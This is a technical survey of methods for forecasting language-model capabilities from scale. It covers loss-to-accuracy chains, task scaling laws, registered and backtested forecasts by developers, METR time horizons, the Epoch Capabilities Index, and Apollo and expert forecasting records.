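### From probability to accuracy, one step at a time

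In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) tested five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known multiple-choice tests. Most of the families came with many intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each question, the researchers measured how closely a model's result tracked the compute used to train the model up to that point.

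A multiple-choice score comes out of a short chain of calculations:

1. The model assigns a log-probability to the text of the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Exponentiating this gives an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed answers gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. The question counts as right if the correct answer has the largest share, and as wrong otherwise.

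On ARC-Challenge, a science test for schoolchildren, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting it to a probability didn't change the correlations, because the models stayed in the same order. After dividing by the total probability of the listed answers, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Turning the resulting shares into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation further. The other tests showed the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the metrics kept this order for each combination of test, model family and summary statistic. They did in at least 82.4% of cases with one standard measure of correlation and in 90.4% with another.

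The division makes scores harder to predict because they then depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. For example, if a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4, it gets the question right when the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong answers, but gets it wrong when one wrong answer has all 0.6. Even an accurate forecast of the 0.4 is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

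A model trained with more compute can even do worse on a particular question. A small model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and the most likely wrong answer 0.0005, and so get the question right. A larger model might give them 0.01 and 0.02. The probability of the correct answer has risen tenfold, as one might have predicted from a smooth trend, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows, but that for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

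These fluctuations generally don't cancel out over a whole test, because accuracy depends on which answer gets the highest probability. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another doesn't change the result if both are far behind, but it can if one of them is close to the lead. The average probability of wrong answers across a test is therefore a poor guide to how many questions a model will get right. The 2023 remedy of using a metric with partial credit does not work here either. The Brier score, which measures how far the model's shares are from a perfect answer, tracked compute about as poorly as the shares themselves.

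Part of the final drop occurs because a single question is scored as either right or wrong. Even if every model above the median in compute gets it right and every model below gets it wrong, the rank correlation with compute can only reach about 0.87. If only the top tenth get it right, the maximum is about 0.52, even though compute still perfectly separates the models that get it right from those that don't. But right-or-wrong scoring can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which happens while the scores are still continuous. A bigger limitation is that the study measured correlations and did not test forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong answer to every question separately, but leave open whether anyone can do it accurately enough.

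### How often task scores follow a law

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that scores follow scaling laws. They checked whether each score rose in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, which is the pattern the simplest forecasts need. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fit this pattern. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were too noisy to follow, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

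The 39% is not an estimate of the share of all abilities that can be forecast, because the 46 tasks are not a random sample of what people want from AI. A score that doesn't follow a straight line may also still follow another curve. The steep rises often look like an S, but the flat beginning of an S-curve contains almost no information about where the rise will come.

More worryingly, the same task can show a clear trend in one group's experiments but not in another's. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of another group, which had used some of the same training text and the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores followed a clean trend while the other's went up and down. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results because that group's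 models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Even the choice of text for measuring the loss mattered. Researchers comparing models trained on different data have to measure their loss on some common text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the common text came from web pages, but worse when it was computer code. A law's success in one laboratory's set-up is therefore fairly weak evidence that it will hold in another's. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may fix much of this, as they did for neural networks, which were once notoriously hard to train.

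### Going through the task's own loss

The most common solution is to forecast in two steps. The forecaster first predicts the *task loss*, meaning the model's average loss on the correct answers to the test questions. This is close to the log-probability at the start of Schaeffer's chain, so it tends to change predictably with compute. The forecaster then uses data from existing models to fit a curve that converts task loss into accuracy. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3, and OLMo's developers used one for their models.

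The conversion curve is usually S-shaped. For a test with four choices it might be

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.70/(1 + e^(10(L − 1))),

where L is the task loss. A model with a task loss of 1.3 would score 28%, barely above guessing. At 1.0 the score would be 60%, and at 0.7 it would be 92%. If all the small models have losses above 1.3, their scores are all close to 25% and the forecaster can't tell where the curve will turn upwards. Near the middle of the curve, small errors also grow. Predicting a loss of 1.05 when the true value is 1.00 costs almost nine percentage points of accuracy.

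Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how much error comes just from converting loss to accuracy. They fitted S-curves for 66 tasks, using general loss on ordinary text instead of task loss, and then predicted accuracy from each model's true future loss. The predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. The error was about four times larger for unfamiliar model families than for repeat runs of familiar ones. Real forecasts would be less accurate because they would also have to predict the loss.

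### One scale for many tests

A developer who can afford only a few training runs gets few points on each curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by using models that other people had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests and looked for a few underlying scales that would account for the scores. One scale, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three scales together explained about 97%.

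With a single scale, the method comes down to two equations:

ability = θ × log(compute) + ν,

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(β × ability + α))).

The numbers θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more out of their compute than others. Multiplying compute by ten raised the ability score by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family but by only 0.13 in the older OPT family. The numbers β and α belong to the task and are the same for every family, so models from all the families can help fit the same curve for a task. This makes it much easier to see a gradual rise that would look like a jump in a family of three or four models.

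Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves, which they could predict using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do at agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal.

These were backtests, and the GPT-4 case was easier than forecasting a future model because some of GPT-4's scores were already known. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, so the researchers used its measured scores on simple tests to place it on the ability scale, then predicted its scores on another test. That is useful when the second test is expensive to run. But to forecast a model that nobody has trained, they would first have to predict its position on the scale, which requires knowing θ and ν for a family whose next recipe may be different.

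### Measuring rare successes

If small models only seem to score zero because the test is too coarse, a finer test should bring back the trend. Hu, Liu and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments found success rates of around 1 in 100,000, used those tiny rates to make forecasts. They found that for many tasks

log(−log(success rate))

falls in nearly a straight line as the logarithm of the number of parameters grows.

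The formula follows from the exact-match example. The chance of getting a whole answer right is e^(−total loss on the answer), so the negative logarithm of the success rate equals that total loss. If the total loss shrinks as a power of model size, as the size term in the loss law does, then its logarithm plotted against the logarithm of model size is a straight line.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 tries and one with a billion parameters succeeds once in 1,000. The total loss on the answer has fallen from 11.5 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase in size also multiplies the loss by 0.6, the success rate will be about 1.6% at 10 billion parameters, 8% at 100 billion and 22% at a trillion.

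On a code-generation task, Hu, Liu and colleagues' prediction differed from the actual result by 0.05%. On other tasks, success rates rose smoothly but faster than the straight-line law predicts, a pattern the researchers call accelerated emergence. Errors in this direction are bad for safety, because a forecaster who trusted the line would expect the ability to arrive later than it does.

The method also has limits. It takes about a million tries to see ten successes at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and a program has to check every try. The method is no use for multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows nothing can still guess the right answer out of four a quarter of the time. And if small models fail because they lack a necessary skill altogether, their rare successes may be flukes that are little help in predicting how larger models will perform.

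### Letting a model do the extrapolating

All these methods rely on a person to choose the right curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to continue the curves. They used data from 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

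NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the S-curves, even though only the S-curves were given the true future loss. NeuNeu also gives a range with each forecast. The ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time. About 90% of the improvement over the S-curves came from using a flexible model and the early scores. The rest came from the token probabilities, and adding average loss did not improve the forecasts.

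The prediction error varied widely between tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, it was about half a percentage point. On BoolQ it was 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the average score. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would end up with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves and 50% for random guessing.

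In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) kept the simple curves but looked for a better input than loss. They show a model a solution written by an expert (in practice, often a stronger AI model) and record how well it predicts each next token. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still be able to predict the steps of a good solution, so these measures can show progress while the test score is still at chance.

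To test this, the researchers used checkpoints from the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to the early part of the run and used them to predict scores on ten multiple-choice tests at the end of the run, after roughly 18 times as much compute. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with their measures, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with their measures and 9.4 with loss. But their measures had the lowest error on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, they missed by 6.9 points, while the curve based on compute was almost exactly right. Each test had only one final score to predict, so some of those hits and misses were surely luck.

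The measures were also good at comparing models. Across 18 models and six hard reasoning tests, rankings from the best combination of measures had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss. This matters because models with equal loss can differ in ability when their training data differ. In another experiment, the measures were applied to tiny models trained on 25 different datasets, and predicted with over 85% accuracy which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Getting equally good rankings from the tiny models' test scores took about 10,000 times more compute.

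Both 2026 methods are more accurate than the curves they replace, but they forecast scores from the early part of a training run that has already begun. Such forecasts could still help a developer decide whether to stop the run or start preparing safeguards. Forecasting a model's scores before training starts is a different problem, because there are no early scores to extend. Patel and colleagues tested their score forecasts on one model and on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and NeuNeu's 66 tasks are also multiple-choice. Neither team has tested whether the forecasts are as accurate for writing long programs or carrying out a task over several hours, where most of the concern about dangerous abilities lies.

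## Have predictions made before training come true?

Several developers have published forecasts for large training runs alongside the results, and most were close. Only some of these forecasts were registered before training. The rest were backtests, which are weaker evidence because they were made after the results were known.

### GPT-4

OpenAI published the best-known forecasts in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. To predict the loss, it fitted the curve

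L(C) = aC^b + c

to small models, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. That makes it a registered prediction, though the public has only OpenAI's word for the date. OpenAI called the accuracy high but gave no figure for the error. It also kept GPT-4's compute secret, so outsiders can't redo the calculation.

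The HumanEval forecast, also registered, was about something more useful, namely whether GPT-4 could write programs that work. The small models behind it used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each problem, OpenAI calculated the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that pass the unit tests. It then took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems, and found that

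−(average log pass rate) ≈ α × C^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants. This is the same kind of law that Hu, Liu and colleagues found for rare successes, except that it uses compute instead of the number of parameters.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves would make the average minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It dropped the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well small models did on them.

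The published chart covers the third-easiest group, which *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes as 23 coding problems. The forecast for that group was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that the other five forecasts were almost as good, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not say how much worse, or why. One reason may be that the forecasting curve lets the pass rate rise to 100%, while a real model may still fail easy problems occasionally for reasons that more compute does not fix.

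The average log pass rate also differs from the score usually quoted. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, its ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score was 67.0%, and OpenAI did not publish a forecast of it.

On another task, extending the trend would have given the wrong answer. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, hindsight neglect, a model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, and models tended to judge the bet by whether it had won. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but it rose with GPT-4, and OpenAI gave the task as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. A downward trend in small models is therefore a poor reason to assume that a larger model will lack a dangerous ability.

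OpenAI said it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped that other developers would do the same. The next forecasts other developers published did not meet that standard.

### Scores on standard tests

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC-Challenge, a science test for schoolchildren. It used the two-step method, first predicting the model's loss on correct answers and then predicting the score from that loss. The first step was based on training runs of at most 10^22 FLOP, while the full model took 3.8 × 10^25, or 3,800 times as much. Meta reported that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score. It wrote that the method makes a forecast possible before training begins, but it did not say when it made this one, so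 the forecast should count as a backtest.

For the second step, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs, so it did not have to guess from weak models alone where accuracy would start to rise. Meta described the method as a way to forecast scores on several tests but showed the result for only one.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a more informative backtest because it includes the forecasts that missed. The team trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict how two models from the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight multiple-choice tests. Training all 16 took 3.2% as much compute as training the smaller OLMo 2 model and 1.3% as much as training the larger. On four tests (MMLU,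 HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), the forecasts for both models were within 2 points. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger.

The larger model's worst forecast was on ARC-Challenge, the test that Meta had chosen to show, where it was too low by 17.5% of the actual score. Bhagia and colleagues then tried forecasting from the loss on ordinary web text instead of the loss on correct answers. For the larger model, this cut the error on ARC-Easy, a simpler version of ARC-Challenge, from 11.4% of the actual score to 1.9%, but raised the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%. Forecasters can't tell which input works better for each test until they have the actual scores.

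The researchers measured how much the loss of one of their small models fluctuated on each test over its last ten checkpoints. Forecast errors tended to be larger on tests where the loss fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer could use these fluctuations to decide which forecasts to trust before seeing any results from the large model.

At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, started from the observation that questions within one test improve at different rates, so a single curve fits the whole test badly. Their method has four steps:

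1. Give each small model 100 tries at every question and record its pass rate.
2. Set aside the questions that no small model ever solves, and group the others by how their pass rates change with model size.
3. Fit a curve to each group and drop the groups that have no usable upward trend.
4. Predict the large model's score on the questions that remain, and convert it into a score for the full test.

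The questions that remained made up about 94% of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 52% of BBH, a set of reasoning problems. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight tests was 1.63 points and the largest was 2.38. (These figures come from the detailed results. The abstract gives the average as 1.36.)

The low error depended on a model that already existed. Xu and colleagues used a finished large model, either Alibaba's Qwen2-72B or one of ByteDance's own, to calibrate the conversion from the partial score to the full one. Without it, the average error rose to 3.96 points, worse than the 3.10 they got by simply extending one curve per test. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no finished model of similar ability to calibrate with. The extrapolation was also short, since the 70-billion-parameter model used only about 27 times as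 much compute as the largest small model. The study also left out the last phase of pretraining, when developers often switch to better data and scores can rise quickly.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate when a larger model will begin to solve the questions they set aside, which may be the ones on the test that matter most for safety.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these forecasts were for pretrained models, before any reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law that covers it. They settled on an S-shaped curve,

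R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B),

where R is the share of attempts at maths problems that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, using a recipe they call ScaleRL, and fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested that differences of up to 0.02 are noise. A larger model also stayed close to its curve when the researchers extended training from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. They published no dated forecast, so these results too are best treated as backtests.

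The 100,000-hour forecast was easier than it sounds. With the fitted values for that run (M of about 10,900 GPU-hours and B of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. The curve mainly had to predict that the model would stop improving. That was still not trivial, because a power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything.

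The curve is also useless if training breaks down, as it did after 6,000 GPU-hours when Khatri and colleagues tried a recipe based on DeepSeek's. They found that runs typically became unstable once 10–15% of answers hit the length limit, so developers can watch for this warning sign.

Khatri and colleagues fitted and checked their curves on problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested theirs on other subjects. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, one on maths and one on maths and code, then continued both to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning.

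They also compared the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly. Later, the maths run stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the mixed run flattened out as the S-curve predicts. A good fit to the first part of a run therefore didn't show which formula would fit the rest.

### Forecasts fixed in public

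The best-documented registered predictions since GPT-4 come from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. One was for the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters and used about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that this forecast, based on 300 times less compute, was accurate to within 0.2%. Marin also uses the Delphi models to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and a maths test.

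Marin then preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a run of similar compute with a different design, in which only 16 billion of the model's 129 billion parameters are active at a time. About a month after launch, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported that the model had done better than forecast. The forecast was wrong in the direction that matters for safety, because the model was stronger than expected.

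*Meta Models* (2026) made a rival forecast of the loss in a third Marin run, in the summer of 2026. The forecast was fixed on 25 August, about five hours before the next loss measurement, using data from four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, its average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's own scaling law. Without the early measurements from the large run, the method's error was 0.0788, so its advantage came from those measurements.

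The run had crashed by 24 September, at about 15% of the planned training, so the forecast of its final loss remains untested. The forecast was 2.031, with a range from 1.850 to 2.455. The loss had already fallen to 2.2525 by the last measurement, well inside that range, so the final loss would probably have been within it too.

### How strong is the record?

| Forecast | Type | Increase in compute | When fixed | When published | Error |
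|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | Registered | At least 10,000× | Shortly after training began | March 2023 | "High accuracy", no figure |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | Registered | At least 1,000× | Before training ended | March 2023 | Small for most groups, no figures |
| Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | Backtest | 3,800× | Not stated | July 2024 | Slightly too low |
| OLMo 2 (13 billion), eight tests | Backtest | About 200× | Not stated | 2024 | 4.2 points on average |
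| ByteDance, eight tests | Backtest | About 27× | Not stated | 2025 | 1.63 points on average |
| ScaleRL, maths problems | Backtest | 2× | Not stated | October 2025 | About 0.005 on the ceiling |
| Delphi, loss | Registered | 300× | In advance | Not stated | Within 0.2% |
| Marin's 129-billion model, loss | Registered | Not stated | At launch | May 2026 | Better than forecast, size not stated |
| Marin's summer run, loss | Registered | Not comparable | 3.84% into training | October 2026 | 0.0216 on average, final loss untested |

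Four of the five registered predictions are about loss. The only one about a test score is OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which is more than three years old, and its error has not been published. There is therefore little evidence that developers can predict test scores in advance, even though the backtests look good.

Developers also choose what to publish, and this can make forecasting look better than it is. Suppose a company makes ten independent forecasts, each with a 30% chance of being close by luck. The chance that at least one will be close is 97%, and the company can publish only that one. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Meta did this. But OpenAI charted one group of problems out of six and Meta showed one test, so readers can't rule it out.

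The choice of questions has a similar effect. Like OpenAI, Xu and colleagues left out questions that small models never solved, and Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests because their results were noisy. These choices were sensible for developing a method, but they mean that the successes mostly concern tasks on which small models had already made some progress.

None of the forecasts in the table was about a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A developer that can predict its next model's loss to within 0.2% may still not know whether that model could do either.

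### What a registry would have to record

An independent registry could fix some of these problems, most basically by proving when each forecast was made. *Meta Models* notes that the timestamp in its own version-control system is no substitute for an independent record. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a study of AI agents, put seven of its registrations in a public repository, where the hosting company's records confirm the times, but kept others only on the researchers' own machines.

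Some of those registrations contain a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches the code, but nobody can work out the file from the code. A company could therefore commit to a forecast with a hash without revealing its plans. But it could also file ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the registry would have to count every hashed forecast and require the company to reveal them all by a set date, at least to an auditor if the subject is too sensitive to publish.

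Each entry would need to specify the test, the prompts and tools, the number of tries, the scoring rule, and a probability or range. It should also record how much compute the largest small run used and whether the forecaster had seen any results from the large one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the gap in compute matters because any error in the fitted exponent throws the forecast off more the further it extends beyond the small runs.

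The registry would also have to keep the forecasts that failed. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) recorded 213 forecasts with odds for 18 small experiments and follow-ups. 110 came true, 75 did not, and 28 could not be scored, for example because part of an experiment never ran. The paper also marked forecasts added after a run started. Such a list lets readers compare the odds with the outcomes.

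No developer has published a comparable prediction for the abilities that its safety policy is meant to detect. A registry of voluntary entries would probably receive mostly loss forecasts, so its operators would have to ask specifically for forecasts about dangerous abilities and about problems that small models never solve.

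## How have trend and expert forecasts fared?

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because it knew its own plans for GPT-4. Outsiders rarely know how much compute the next model will get or how its developer will train it, so most of them plot the best results so far by date and extend the line, or they ask experts. Those who extend the line don't have to predict spending, chips and training methods separately, because the past rate of progress already reflects all three. But they can't tell from the line when one of the three is about to change.

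### How long a task can a model do?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend of this kind. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Models usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours.

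METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

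METR measured GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025). These figures imply a b of about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

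In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster than before. The last column of this table extends each trend for one year from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

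| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

The same data therefore support forecasts that differ by a factor of almost five after only a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in November 2026 METR found that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That result is closest to the middle row, but METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime, so it isn't a clean test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who published the update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

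Long tasks are the main difficulty. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. It said that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Such an error scales every horizon equally, so it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months.

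Doublings of the time horizon are also not all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in how difficult they are for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models made the easier jump between 2023 and late 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the choice of scale. That choice can't explain the growth since 2025, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

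### One index for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests instead of timing people on one set of tasks. It gives each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores with an S-curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI, a research group, sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

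Epoch AI looked at the best score to date on the index from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that two straight lines fitted better than one. The slope was 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo, released that month, scores about 127. Extending the earlier slope from there would have given a forecast of about 141 for November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. That forecast would have been too low by about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate.

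The evidence for the break comes from just 17 record-setting models. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval was March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break and 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up. The two-line fit beat the single line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on the criterion.

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. But the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after the whole interval for the date of the break. The mismatch probably arises because Epoch required the two trend lines to meet. If progress jumped in September, such lines could fit the jump only by changing slope earlier.

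A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), supports this. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests), separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

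The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also found that one steady trend fitted the whole period from June 2023 to February 2026, with horizons doubling about every five months. However, a language model estimated how long the tasks would take humans. Epoch warns that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

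### Apollo's forecasts for early 2026

Both of these trends describe the past, so readers have to extend them to get a forecast. In February 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published forecasts in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). The paper first compared six methods. Two predicted a test score directly from training compute or release date. The other four predicted a model's general ability and then converted it into a score. They measured general ability using either PC-1, the main scale that Ruan and colleagues had extracted from many tests, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

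The team backtested the methods on 38 models and six tests, always fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. These were the typical errors for the best models, in percentage points (root mean square):

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used only the date and an ability scale. This is encouraging for forecasts based on dates, but some of the test windows covered only two months, and the team then forecast almost a year ahead. It chose the Elo method because many leading models had no PC-1 score.

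Apollo made separate forecasts for simple and elaborate agent set-ups because the set-up greatly affected scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Apollo's simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up.

For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up and 87% with the best one. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the higher forecast. The same model scored about 74% with mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. That is about 20 points above the lower forecast, though the comparison is rough because the simple set-up in the forecast was not identical. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasts were 55% and 66%, both below the roughly 82% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5.

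The forecasters had expected the gap between simple and elaborate set-ups on SWE-bench to stay at around 30 points, but it shrank to about 7. This is probably because developers had begun to train models directly to use tools and correct their own mistakes, which the elaborate set-ups used to help with. Apollo Research had warned in its summary of the study (2025) that the method did not account for such changes, and that some of the team thought the forecasts were too conservative. The forecasts for Cybench and the simple set-up did turn out to be too conservative, but the 87% forecast did not.

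Apollo gave ranges for dates rather than for the January scores. Its 95% interval for when a system would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027, with a best guess of March 2026. The interval for matching experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The second range reflects the uncertainty, but it is so wide that almost no outcome could have counted against it.

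### Experts and crowds

Forecasters who use judgement can account for things a fitted line leaves out, such as a promising new method, but they have still mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

An early case involved MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. In August 2021, the best models solved about 7% of them. Professional forecasters working for the researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that models would solve 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model solved 50.3% in June 2022.

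The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and studies their accuracy, found a similar error in forecasts about a more dangerous subject. It asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) when an AI system would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts expected this after 2030. By the time the institute published the results in July 2025, tests with the biosecurity group SecureBio had shown that OpenAI's o3 was already at that level. The experts thought the risk of a human-caused epidemic would be much higher once AI had this ability, so they had also misjudged how soon that higher risk would apply.

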